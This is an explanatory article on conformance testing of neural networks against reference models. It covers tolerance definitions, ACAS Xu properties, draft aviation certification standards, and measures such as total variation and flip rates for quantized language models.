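# Conformance testing of neural network models against reference implementations

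## The parts of a conformance claim

Conformance testing checks whether a product meets a specification, technical standard or contract. Compiler writers, for example, run suites of test programs to check that a compiler follows the definition of its language. To test a neural network, a tester compares the model under test, called the candidate, with a written specification or with a reference, which is a model or implementation that people already trust. The result supports or refutes a conformance claim, which is a statement that the candidate stays within a given tolerance of the reference or specification over a given set of inputs.

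References matter more for networks than for most software, because a full written specification rarely exists. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, points out that nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat in a picture or translate English into Hindi correctly, which is why people use learned models for these tasks. By contrast, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, count agreement between two networks among the few network properties that are comparatively easy to formalize. The reference network gives an output for every input, so the tester only needs to specify how far the new network's output may differ from it.

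### A network as a fixed function

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. An image classifier, for example, turns pixel values into one score per class. A typical layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b, and applies a simple non-linear function to each result. This function is usually ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. With ReLU, the layer outputs ReLU(Wx + b), which becomes the input to the next layer. Each step, such as the matrix multiplication, is called an operator.

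Training adjusts the weights. When it ends they stay fixed, and what remains is an ordinary mathematical function f, with one output f(x) for each input x. (Computers round their arithmetic, which disturbs this picture a little.)

A classifier's raw scores are its logits. The softmax function turns logits z₁ to zₙ into probabilities by dividing each exp(zᵢ) by the sum exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ). The results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The class with the largest logit gets the largest probability and is the prediction. Language models work the same way, with tokens, the words or pieces of words that could come next, as their classes.

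The distance between two outputs can be measured by subtracting them and taking a norm, a measure of a vector's size. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) lists the common norms: L1 (Manhattan) is the sum of the absolute values, L2 is the Euclidean length, and L∞ (Chebyshev) is the largest absolute value. If two classifiers' logits differ by 0.3, −0.4 and 0, the distance is 0.7 in L1, 0.5 in L2 and 0.4 in L∞.

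Two common ways to shrink a network are quantization and pruning. Quantization stores the weights, and sometimes the intermediate results, with fewer digits. Pruning sets some weights to zero or removes neurons, the individual units of a layer.

### The five parts

Every conformance claim has five parts, and a claim that leaves one of them open is not yet testable.

1. The standard, which is a reference model or a written specification.
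2. The candidate.
3. The input region, the set of inputs that the claim covers.
4. The distance between outputs, with its tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as agreement.
5. The quantifier, which is either "every input in the region" or a stated share of them.

Paulsen and Wang (2020), in *NeuroDiff*, state all five parts in one formula: for all x in X, |f′(x) − f(x)| < ε. The standard is f, the candidate is f′, the input region is X, the tolerance on the absolute difference is ε, and the quantifier is "for all". A written specification can replace f. Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, define correctness by describing the relevant states of the world and how each state produces an input to the network. They bound the network's error against the true state for every input of interest.

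A single neuron can show how much each part of the claim matters. The worked example in *NeuroDiff* contains a unit that computes ReLU(1.9x₁ − 1.9x₂). Here that unit is the reference, and the candidate is the same unit with its weights rounded to whole numbers, ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂). When x₁ exceeds x₂, the two outputs differ by 0.1 times the gap between the inputs. Otherwise both are zero. The claim is that the outputs differ by less than 0.3 on at least 95 percent of inputs, with x₁ and x₂ drawn uniformly between −2 and 2. The outputs differ by 0.3 or more only where x₁ exceeds x₂ by at least 3. This region is a corner of area 0.5 in a square of area 16, or 3.1 percent of the inputs, so the candidate passes. Each further row of the table changes one part of the claim and keeps the same candidate.

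| Part changed | New value | Inputs outside the tolerance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.1% | Pass |
| Standard | Reference weights 1.8 and −1.8 | 19.5% | Fail |
| Input region | x₁ and x₂ between −3 and 3 | 12.5% | Fail |
| Tolerance | 0.2 | 12.5% | Fail |
| Distance, with its tolerance | 5% of the reference's output | 50% | Fail |
| Quantifier | Every input | 3.1% | Fail |

A single counterexample refutes the claim in the last row. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −2, the reference returns 7.6 and the candidate returns 8.0.

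Published conformance claims are often incomplete. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed language model is equivalent to its original. The claims came from method papers, model cards and vendors' documentation, and none had declared a numerical tolerance in advance. The sample is small, and Singh does not call any of the claims false, but readers cannot check a claim of "negligible degradation" without a stated limit on how much degradation counts as negligible.

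### When the question comes up

People need a conformance test when they move or replace a network and want its behaviour to stay the same. The standard a tester can reasonably set depends on whether the weights have changed.

In the first case, the same weights run on a new chip or under new software. The function is mathematically identical, but rounding can make the outputs differ. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that different hardware, or a different order of computation, can give slightly different results even at the same numerical precision. An exact match is still possible when the implementation is designed for it. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), Cooper, Jeong and colleagues fixed the order of every addition in a language model's linear layers (the matrix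 multiplications) and got bit-for-bit identical results from those layers on three generations of Nvidia processors. They did not change the model's other operators, so the guarantee does not cover them.

When a tool converts a network from one file format to another, a tester checks the weights and the outputs separately. If the converter keeps the numerical precision, the stored weights should match exactly, and the tester can compare them number by number. The outputs depend on the program that runs the new file, so the tester compares them within a tolerance, as with any other change of software.

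A customer using a model served by someone else can send and receive text but cannot inspect the weights. The provider may be running the original model or a quantized version. Even an honest provider's choice of inference engine (the software that executes the model) can affect results considerably. *Grounded Inference* (2026) reports that changing only the engine, on identical hardware, can move the same model's benchmark scores by up to 16.6 percentage points. The figure comes from another study and is a maximum, so it is little guide to the typical case. It does suggest that a customer who demands exact agreement with the reference will reject honest providers as well as dishonest ones.

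A conformance claim should not require an exact match once the weights change. Teuber and colleagues list quantization, pruning, retraining and student-teacher training, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, as known uses for equivalence checks. A quantized network will generally give different outputs from the original, and so will a pruned one unless the removed neurons would have produced zero throughout the input region. Retraining is usually meant to change some of the answers, so a claim about a retrained network makes sense only over inputs where the old behaviour was worth keeping. A student may have fewer layers or a different design from its teacher, in which case only their outputs can be compared.

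In *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) observed that most compression techniques lack a formal proof of correctness and rely only on empirical evidence. That evidence is usually a benchmark score, which does not measure agreement with the original network.

### Accuracy, robustness and reproducibility

Accuracy is agreement with an answer key. Two models can have the same accuracy and still disagree, because each may be right on questions the other gets wrong. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found this pattern across several compression techniques in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. Answers changed from correct to incorrect and from incorrect to correct in similar proportions, so accuracy barely changed. They call these changes flips.

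Singh examined 1,707 comparisons from public evaluation records. In 145 of them, a compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as its baseline, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. In a controlled experiment, two rival 4-bit quantizations of one model scored 0.58 points apart on 1,000 mathematics problems. Between one version and the other, 9.1 percent of the answers changed from correct to wrong and 8.5 percent changed from wrong to correct. This was the most extreme of eight such comparisons.

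Measured accuracy can also change while conformance stays perfect. In one of Singh's exploratory runs, a change to the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's text raised its measured accuracy from 0.232 to 0.566, even though every token of the model's output stayed the same. A candidate that conforms to its reference also reproduces the reference's mistakes.

Counting changed choices directly reveals differences that accuracy can miss. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of how far a small decision model can shrink before its choices change, records a flip whenever the compressed model's top option differs from that of the uncompressed model with the same training. The count also includes changes from one wrong answer to another, which don't affect accuracy.

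A robustness claim compares one model's outputs on two inputs, whereas the simplest conformance claim compares two models' outputs on one input. In Albarghouthi's example, a network is robust around a picture c if it assigns the same class to c and to any picture whose pixels each differ from those of c by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. A network can have either property without the other. One that classifies every picture as a dog is robust but does not conform to any useful reference, and an exact copy of a fragile network conforms to the original but is just as fragile.

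Reproducibility means getting the same result on a second run. A candidate can be perfectly reproducible and still differ from the reference every time. Cooper and colleagues note that a single device typically gives the same output from run to run, but that two different processor designs need not use the same sequence of arithmetic operations. They also found a source of divergence unrelated to arithmetic. One model's prompt template inserted the current date, so tests that ran past midnight fed different text to supposedly identical set-ups. This produced divergence of up to 37.6 percent across prompts where there would otherwise have been none. They fixed the date, and any comparison needs this sort of precaution because it can test agreement only when both set-ups receive the same input.

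If a reference's outputs vary slightly between runs, that variation limits how tight a tolerance can be. *Sirius-Tiamat* measures it by rerunning the uncompressed model with different batch sizes (the number of inputs processed together) and row orders, and counting the flips. This count is the noise floor, and differences below it are not evidence against a candidate.

### Too many inputs to check

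If a region is small enough, you can settle a claim about every input in it by running both models on all of them. A network that takes two numbers, each with 256 possible values, has 65,536 possible inputs, and a laptop can run them all quickly.

Testing a model on every possible image is infeasible, even when the images are small. Handwritten digits in the standard MNIST collection are 28 by 28 pixels, and each of the 784 pixels can take any of 256 grey levels, so there are 256^784 possible images, or about 10^1888. A machine that checked a billion billion images a second for the age of the universe would check fewer than 10^36 of them.

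Most of these images are of no interest. *SINVAD* (2020), which presents a method for generating test images, notes that random grey images of this size mostly look like static. Restricting the claim to realistic pictures makes it more relevant but hardly reduces the number of images it covers. If each pixel in an image of one digit can change by at most one grey level, which is too little for anyone to see, there are still at least 2^784 variants, or about 10^236.

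Testers therefore rely on evidence from proof, search and sampling. A proof covers every input in the region at once. In a worked example, Paulsen and Wang round the weights of a network with two hidden layers to whole numbers. They show that, for all inputs between −2 and 2, the difference between the full network's original and rounded outputs lies between −1.65 and 1.18. This proves the claim for a tolerance of 2 but leaves it undecided for a tolerance of 1, because the bounds are cautious and the true differences may be smaller. Their tool can therefore return "verified" or "undetermined", but never "fail".

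Search methods look for inputs on which the models disagree. One counterexample refutes a claim that the models agree on every input, but not a claim that they agree on 95 percent of inputs. An unsuccessful search leaves the question open because, as Paulsen and Wang say of testing tools in general, such methods cannot guarantee that no disagreement exists.

Sampling draws inputs at random from a stated distribution and supports claims about a share of the inputs from that distribution. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes trading certainty about every input for a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. The guarantee applies in use only to the extent that the distribution matches the inputs the candidate will receive.

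## Written specifications and reference models as standards

A written specification is a condition on a network's inputs and outputs that must hold for every input in a given set. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, write it as F(x, y) ≤ 0, where x is the input and y is the network's output. One of their examples is a network that predicts how a pendulum moves. A real pendulum loses energy to friction, so the predicted next state must never have more energy than the current one. F is the energy of the predicted state minus the energy of the current state.

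A tester can check this condition without knowing where the pendulum will actually be, which makes it easy to apply but weak. A network that always predicts no movement would satisfy it on every input.

A reference model fits the same formula. If r(x) is the reference's output and ε is the tolerance, the condition is |y − r(x)| − ε ≤ 0. This condition fixes the candidate's output to within ε everywhere in the region, whereas the pendulum condition only rules out some outputs.

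### The oracle problem

In software testing, an oracle is whatever determines the right output for a test. A sorting program has a simple one, since anyone can check that the result is in order and no item is missing. A learned model usually has none, because nobody has written down the right answer for most inputs. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, points out that if we could specify when a picture shows a dog, we probably wouldn't need a network to recognise one.

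People can supply answers for only a limited number of individual inputs. In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) had 4,288 samples with known answers for a network that estimates a helicopter's weight, and 2,000 for one that estimates the loads on the aircraft.

A reference removes this limit, because it supplies an expected output for any input a tester cares to generate. But that output can be wrong. Take a classifier and a picture of a cat:

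| Case | Reference | Candidate | Does a conformance test flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | cat | cat | No |
| Only the reference right | cat | dog | Yes |
| Only the candidate right | dog | cat | Yes |
| Both wrong alike | dog | dog | No |
| Both wrong differently | dog | fox | Yes |

When the models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the test doesn't show which. If they make the same mistake, the test doesn't detect it. This matters most when the candidate is a compressed or converted copy of the reference, because such a copy tends to repeat the reference's mistakes.

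A candidate model that is more accurate than the reference can still fail a conformance test, because every input that only one of them gets right counts as a disagreement. Suppose only the candidate is right on a share a of the inputs, and only the reference is right on a share b. The candidate's accuracy is then higher by a − b, while the two models disagree on at least a + b of the inputs. A candidate that is five percentage points more accurate must therefore disagree with the reference on at least 5 percent of inputs, so it fails any test that requires 98 percent agreement.

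People can tell the improvements from the new errors by labelling only the flagged inputs. If two models disagree on 2 percent of 10,000 pictures, people need to label only 200 pictures instead of all 10,000.

### ACAS Xu under both standards

ACAS Xu is the unmanned-aircraft version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System, which recommends a manoeuvre when another aircraft comes too close. It chooses among five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Its designers modelled encounters between aircraft as a decision problem under uncertainty and computed a score for each advisory in each situation. The table of scores takes up about two gigabytes, which is too large for practical flight control systems. Julian and colleagues compressed it into 45 small networks totalling 2.4 megabytes, a reduction of more than 800 times (Jia and Rinard, 2021,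 *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*).

Here the table is the reference and the networks are the candidates. Julian and colleagues trained the networks to approximate the table's scores, with a larger penalty wherever a network and the table recommended different advisories. They trained the networks to give scores rather than only the best advisory because the system also uses the scores to cope with uncertain sensor measurements.

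Even a table this size lists scores only for a grid of situations, so it has no entries to compare with a network's outputs between grid points. Jia and Rinard close these gaps by rounding every sensor reading to the nearest grid point before it reaches the network. This gives every input a table entry and adds about 2 percent to the running time.

Jia and Rinard could not compare the original networks with the original table. The networks are public, but Julian and colleagues told them that the training data could not be released for regulatory reasons. Jia and Rinard therefore generated their own table with modified open-source software and trained two networks on one part of it, which has 860,672 entries. The smaller network, with five hidden layers of 50 neurons, matched the table's advisory on 96.87 percent of the entries. The larger one, with seven layers of 100 neurons, matched it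 on 98.54 percent.

Jia and Rinard consider this accurate enough for practical use. The smaller network still differs from the table on roughly 26,900 entries, and the larger one on roughly 12,600. The percentages also give every entry equal weight, regardless of how often the situation occurs in flight or how dangerous a wrong turn would be.

Written properties can single out the dangerous situations. Katz and colleagues proposed a set of them as a sanity check on the original networks. In words, the property known as φ9 requires a network to recommend "strong left" when an intruder is close, even if the previous advisory was "weak right". It applies to the network for aircraft that are five seconds from losing their vertical separation, and it covers inputs that meet these conditions:

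- distance to the intruder: 2000 ≤ ρ ≤ 7000
- angle to the intruder: −0.4 ≤ θ ≤ −0.14
- heading of the intruder: −3.141592 ≤ ψ ≤ −3.131592
- own speed: 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 150
- intruder's speed: 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 150

Distances are in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, so the intruder is 8 to 23 degrees off the aircraft's nose and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction. If the highest score determines the advisory, as in Jia and Rinard's account, the output condition is that the "strong left" score exceeds the other four. In the notation of Qin and colleagues, F is the largest of those four scores minus the "strong left" score.

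Only 60 of the 860,672 grid points, or about 0.007 percent, fall in this region. φ9 does not constrain the network anywhere else, while the table constrains it at every grid point. However, anyone with the public networks can check φ9 without the original table, and φ9 has become a standard benchmark for verification algorithms.

Written properties can also contain mistakes. Jia and Rinard define φ9 as requiring "strong left", but describe their experiment as checking for "weak right". This is presumably a slip, but a tool given the second version would prove or refute the wrong property.

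Checking a network against both standards helps locate a fault. If the network agrees with the table but violates φ9, either the table or the property is wrong, and retraining the network to match the table more closely will not help. If the table satisfies φ9 but the network violates it, the compression introduced the error.

### The trained model as a requirement in aviation

In conventional avionics, engineers write requirements and trace each piece of source code back to one of them, but they cannot trace a trained network's weights this way. Two standards bodies, SAE International and the European organisation EUROCAE, are jointly drafting a standard for avionics that use trained networks, called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. The draft divides development into two stages. Developers first train a model and verify it against data. They then write a description of the trained model,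 which becomes the specification for the software that runs on the aircraft. The programmers need to know only what the trained model would compute, not what a correct weight estimate is.

A written specification can serve as a standard only if it has a single meaning. Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti (2023), in *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation*, show how easily a description can have two, using the example of max pooling. This operator keeps the largest value in each small window of an image, and software often pads the image's border so that the windows fit. Of two common training frameworks, Keras pads only the right and bottom edges, while PyTorch pads opposite edges equally. A description that says "max pooling with padding" therefore leaves the programmer to guess which is meant. The ONNX format, which many tools use to exchange models, does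 not fully solve the problem. Valot and colleagues use it but find that some of its operator definitions lack critical details. Jenn's *SONNX* describes a working group that is preparing a stricter version for safety-related systems.

How closely must the software match the trained model? In 2023, Gauffriau and colleagues took the draft standard to mean that the target should "exactly" reproduce the model's execution. Valot and colleagues, writing two years later, distinguish two ways to meet the draft and the corresponding guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA):

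- **Exact replication** means that the software's outputs equal the trained model's outputs to the last bit. The description must then fix the number formats, the order of every elementary operation and the way the processor carries out and rounds each one.
- **Approximate replication** allows the outputs to differ by a stated margin, provided the properties that the developers verified on the trained model still hold.

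Valot and colleagues call exact replication "a quite hard constraint" and recommend approximate replication. They also write that the objectives are open to interpretation, so the distinction between exact and approximate replication is partly their own proposal. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer summarise one of EASA's objectives as showing that moving a model from its training environment does not degrade its behaviour. That allows small differences, provided they do not make the behaviour worse.

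Neither document is yet a final rule. ED-324 was still a draft in October 2026, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gave 31 December 2026 as the target date for publication. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) had given an earlier expected date, the second quarter of 2025, for a first public version. By August 2025 the committee's own presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026, after a first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. The first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not change afterwards. It will also exclude aviation's two most critical assurance levels, A and B.

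EASA's current guidance on machine learning is Issue 02 of its concept paper, published on 6 March 2024 (Waller, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*). The paper sets out what EASA expects from applicants while formal rules are being prepared. EASA opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply these specifications to individual areas of aviation.

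### When validity carries over

The two-stage process saves developers from repeating every verification step on the aircraft's hardware. They argue instead that the candidate is valid because the reference was validated and the candidate conforms to it. Stated in full, this argument has four premises.

1. The reference has the required property on an input region A, with a margin to spare.
2. On an input region B, the candidate's outputs differ from the reference's by at most ε.
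3. A difference of ε in the outputs cannot use up the margin.
4. Region B contains all of region A.

The candidate therefore has the property on region A. Valot and colleagues express the first three premises in a formula. Let M be a model's error against the true answers, R the largest acceptable error, and g the margin. If M is at most R − g for the reference, and a difference of ε can add at most g to M, then M is at most R for the candidate.

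The simplest case is a limit on the largest error. The candidate's error is at most the reference's error plus the difference between the candidate and the reference. On the test data for the helicopter weight estimator, the reference's largest error was 0.55 and the limit was 1.0. This leaves a margin of about 0.44 (the published figures are rounded), and any candidate within 0.44 of the reference on those data meets the limit. If the reference's largest error had been exactly 1.0, the margin would be zero and the candidate would have to reproduce the reference exactly.

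When a model must meet several requirements, the tightest one sets the tolerance. For the weight estimator, this was R², a measure of how much of the variation in the true values the model explains. Valot and colleagues derived a tolerance of 0.008 from the reference's score of 0.841 and the required minimum of 0.83. The 32-bit version on an embedded processor differed from the reference by at most 0.0000007, and a version with 16-bit floating-point numbers by 0.003, so both passed. A version with 12-bit integers differed by 0.02 and failed. Its R² may still meet the minimum, but the developers cannot infer that from the reference and must measure it directly.

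The third premise is easy to get wrong, and the derivation of the 0.008 tolerance has a gap. For both R² and the mean squared error, Valot and colleagues use the reference's bias to calculate how much of the margin a difference of ε can use up. The bias is the average signed error, so positive and negative errors cancel. If a reference has errors of +1 and −1 on two inputs, its bias is zero. If the candidate then shifts its outputs by +0.1 and −0.1, the errors grow to +1.1 and −1.1, and the mean squared error rises from 1 to 1.21. The formula, ε² + 2ε|bias|, allows for a rise of only 0.01. Replacing the bias with the average size of the errors gives a bound that always holds. With the published figures for the weight estimator, this cuts the tolerance from 0.008 to about 0.003. The 32-bit version is still within the limit by a factor of thousands, but the 16-bit floating-point version is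 now right at the limit.

For a property such as φ9, the margin is the gap between the score for "strong left" and the next-highest score. The margin in the reference must be more than twice the tolerance ε on each score, because one score may fall by ε while the other rises by ε.

The fourth premise fails when someone validates the reference on one set of inputs and compares the candidate on another. Another ACAS Xu property, φ1, concerns aircraft flying at 1,145 feet per second or more. The table Jia and Rinard generated only covers speeds up to 200 feet per second, so perfect agreement with it would not be evidence about φ1.

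Testing on a sample also does not fully establish the second premise. Valot and colleagues compared their models only on the test data, and they concede that this "might not be sufficient nor appropriate" for verifying an implementation. They suggest either proving that the difference stays within the limit or bounding the probability that it exceeds the limit. If both premises hold only for a share of inputs, the shares of exceptions must be added. Suppose the reference is right on at least 99 percent of inputs and the candidate gives the same answer on at least 98 percent of inputs from the same distribution. The candidate is then right on at least 97 percent. This calculation has no basis if the two figures come from different distributions.

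Matching outputs does not show that an implementation shares the reference model's other properties. Aviation software, for example, must have a known worst-case running time, and a slow program can give exactly the same answers as a fast one. Conformance arguments for control loops need further assumptions, because each output affects the next input and small differences can build up.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is concerned that the draft standard concentrates on how developers build a model rather than on evaluating what they deploy. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for properties such as the model's expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and to show that the deployed system meets them. The FAA and Collins Aerospace have already agreed on a method of compliance for a small network that suggests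 cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computation. Under this approach, conformance to the trained model can help explain why the deployed network works, but the applicant must still produce evidence about the deployed network itself.

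## How close two outputs must be

How closely two outputs must agree depends on their use. If a pilot reads a weight estimate from a display, the size of the error matters. If software acts only on a classifier's top class, the scores can differ a good deal without any effect, as long as the top class is the same.

Two networks f₁ and f₂ are **ε-equivalent** on an input region X if ‖f₁(x) − f₂(x)‖ < ε for every x in X, where ‖·‖ is a chosen norm. Teuber and colleagues recommended this definition in 2021 for regression, where a network predicts quantities. The choice of norm can greatly change the measured distance. If each of 1,000 outputs differs by 0.01, the distance is 0.01 in L∞ and 10 in L1.

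Two networks are **top-1 equivalent** on X if, for every x in X, both give the highest score to the same class. This criterion suits classification. Under the formal definition in Teuber et al. (2024), a class that ties for first place in the reference must also come first in the candidate, so a candidate that breaks the tie fails. Ties are common when software stores logits in a 16-bit format such as bfloat16. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Almeida Felicio, 2026) reports exact ties between the top two tokens at 0.15 to 6.21 percent of positions, depending on the model and the text.

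Two outputs can match within a tolerance ε without giving the same predicted class, and vice versa. Logits of (2.0, 1.9) and (1.95, 1.96) differ by at most 0.06 but give different classes. Logits of (10, 0) and (4, 0) differ by as much as 6 but give the same class. Adding 100 to every logit changes neither the class nor the softmax probabilities, but the result would fall outside any reasonable ε.

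### Using the reference's confidence

A small change in the logits can change the predicted class only when the top classes have similar logits. Pruning almost always changes some of these close decisions, so top-1 equivalence rarely holds over a large input region. Teuber and colleagues therefore proposed **δ-top-1 equivalence**, which requires the two models to predict the same class only on inputs where the reference gives some class a probability of at least δ, with δ no lower than one half. It places no requirement on the candidate's confidence.

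This definition connects the other two. Let the reference's logits be z₁ to zₙ and its probabilities p₁ to pₙ.

1. Suppose pᵢ ≥ δ. The probabilities add up to 1, so every other class j has pⱼ ≤ 1 − δ.
2. It follows that pᵢ/pⱼ ≥ δ/(1 − δ).
3. Softmax divides every exponential by the same sum, so pᵢ/pⱼ = exp(zᵢ − zⱼ). Taking logarithms gives zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ ln(δ/(1 − δ)). This is the least lead that class i can have over any other class.
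4. If every logit changes by less than ε, the lead shrinks by less than 2ε, as with the margin for φ9. Class i stays ahead if its lead was at least 2ε.

ε-equivalence in the L∞ norm guarantees the same class wherever the reference's confidence δ satisfies ln(δ/(1 − δ)) ≥ 2ε, or equivalently δ ≥ 1/(1 + exp(−2ε)). The minimum confidence is about 0.55 for ε = 0.1, 0.73 for ε = 0.5, and 0.98 for ε = 2. The logits (2.0, 1.9) give a confidence of only 0.525, so a tolerance of 0.1 does not guarantee the same class for them.

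The guarantee is conservative, because many decisions stay the same under much larger changes. It also excludes inputs that a tester with access to the logits could cover by using the lead directly. For example, if a reference gives one class a probability of 0.4 and six others 0.1 each, its confidence is below one half, but its top logit leads the next by ln 4, or about 1.39.

One objection to δ-top-1 equivalence is that the reference's own confidence determines which inputs it covers. The reference may be unsure about the inputs where a mistake would do serious harm, and the claim then excludes them. Teuber and colleagues reply that the tester already trusts the reference, and that other researchers are working on training calibrated networks. A calibrated network is right on about 90 percent of the inputs to which it assigns 90 percent confidence, and likewise at other confidence levels.

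The δ-top-1 guarantee holds above the confidence threshold δ whether or not the reference is calibrated, because it concerns agreement and not correctness. Calibration is only partial evidence that the excluded inputs are safe to leave out, because it is an average over some distribution of inputs. A calibrated network can still be badly overconfident on a rare group of inputs or on a kind absent from its training data. Developers who claim δ-top-1 equivalence should therefore report the share of inputs on which the reference's confidence reaches δ, and they should cover dangerous situations with separate written properties.

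Some evidence suggests that low-confidence answers are less likely to be correct. Dutta and colleagues measured the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the gap averaged 0.758 when the answer was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Changes to confident decisions can still reveal a poor candidate. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) compared two ways of spacing the levels to which 4-bit quantization rounds the weights. The worse one changed the top token up to three times as often as the better one, and the ratio was largest where the original model was most certain.

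### Distances between probability distributions

A language model often draws its next token at random from its probabilities. The whole distribution then affects what users receive, and a comparison of top tokens misses part of the change. Testers mostly use one of two distances between the reference's probabilities p and the candidate's probabilities q:

- **Total variation** is half the sum of |p(v) − q(v)| over all tokens v. It lies between 0 and 1 and equals the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.
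- **Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence** is the sum of p(v) ln(p(v)/q(v)). It is zero when the distributions match and has no upper limit.

The two pairs of logits show how differently these measures behave:

| Reference | Candidate | Largest logit difference | Same class? | Total variation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.0, 1.9) | (1.95, 1.96) | 0.06 | No | 0.027 | 0.0015 |
| (10, 0) | (4, 0) | 6 | Yes | 0.018 | 0.018 |

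Total variation is larger for the first pair, but KL divergence is about twelve times larger for the second. KL divergence is small for the first pair because the reference splits its probability almost evenly, so the positive and negative terms in the sum nearly cancel. Swapping the reference and candidate raises the second pair's KL divergence from 0.018 to 0.090, so a tolerance on KL divergence must specify the direction.

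Almeida Felicio proves that the top token can change only if the total variation at that position is at least half the gap between the reference's two highest probabilities. The probability lost by the old top token and gained by the new one must together cover the gap, and neither change can exceed the total variation. In the first pair, the gap is 0.050 and the total variation is 0.027, just above the 0.025 needed for a change to be possible.

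Helcig and colleagues use the quantity 1 − total variation, averaged over positions, and call it the expected acceptance rate. It is the probability that two samplers, one for each model, produce the same token when their random draws are matched as well as possible. If a model gives each of two tokens a probability of one half, two copies of it have a rate of 1, but they agree only half the time if they draw independently. The rate applies to one token at a time, so matching the draws token by token at a rate of 0.99 would give identical text over 100 tokens only about 37 percent of the time.

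### What equal accuracy leaves open

Two models can each answer 90 percent of a benchmark correctly and still disagree on 20 percent of the items, if they have no wrong items in common. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they disagree on none. For two models with accuracy α, *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) gives the possible share of items that both get right as 2α − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to α. At 60 percent accuracy, this share can be anywhere from 20 to 60 percent.

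Equal accuracy is good evidence of agreement only when the accuracy is very high. Two models that are each right 99.9 percent of the time can disagree on at most 0.2 percent of items. Language models reach that accuracy on few benchmarks.

In 2024, Dutta and colleagues tested six quantization schemes on seven tasks, using models such as Llama 2 that are now several generations old. Accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of the original models', but up to 13.6 percent of answers flipped.

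The gains and losses nearly balance, even though a changed answer has more ways to be wrong than right. The proposed explanation is that wrong answers change more easily because the model was less sure of them. In one 4-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, 5.0 percent of the correct answers changed, compared with 13.2 percent of the incorrect ones. Some of those incorrect answers became correct, which made up for much of the loss.

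Their count of flips leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. Including these would have raised the count by 19 percent on one benchmark and 43 percent on MMLU. Almeida Felicio uses "flip" for any change of the top token, which is the definition that top-1 equivalence requires. Two reports can therefore give different flip rates for the same pair of models.

### Measuring quantized models

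Almeida Felicio compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models with their originals. Each copy and its original received the same preceding text at every position, so one changed token could not cause further differences later. The share of positions where the top token changed was close to the average total variation. The ratio between the two had a median of 1.05, and 95 percent of the ratios lay between 0.89 and 1.29. An average total variation of 0.03 therefore suggests that the top token has changed at about 3 percent of positions.

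This pattern is an observed regularity and will not hold for every candidate. In a later test on new models, one model's median ratio on computer code fell to 0.91. Almeida Felicio did not test fine-tuned models, whose changes may follow a different pattern.

KL divergence is harder to convert into a number of changed tokens because, for small shifts in the logits, it grows with the square of the shift, while the number of changed tokens grows roughly in proportion to the shift. Some developers train a model in advance to tolerate quantization. In Almeida Felicio's tests, this training reduced KL divergence to between 29 and 57 percent of its value under ordinary quantization, but reduced the number of changed tokens only to between 55 and 77 percent.

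A hundred tokens with a KL divergence of 0.01 each have the same average as one token with 1.0 and 99 with zero, although many more decisions may change in the first case. This matters most when readers compare figures from different reports. Among pairs of altered models whose flip rates differed by at least 10 percent, KL divergence ranked 10.8 percent of pairs in the wrong order when both the original model and the text could differ, compared with 1.3 percent for total variation. When the original model and text were the same, KL divergence misranked only 0.2 percent, so it works well for choosing among versions of one model.

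Testers often have several measures available. The standard comparison in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, reports KL divergence, top-1 agreement and perplexity (*Shifter Quantization*, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, so it has the same weakness as accuracy. Better predictions of some tokens can offset worse predictions of others.

*Accuracy is Not Enough* (Qamar, Sparrenberg et al., 2026) reports large differences between models with similar benchmark scores. Two 4-bit versions of Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.2 and 32.1 percent on MMLU, with flip rates of 2.5 and 2.9 percent, but the second version's total variation from the original was four times the first's (0.221 versus 0.055).

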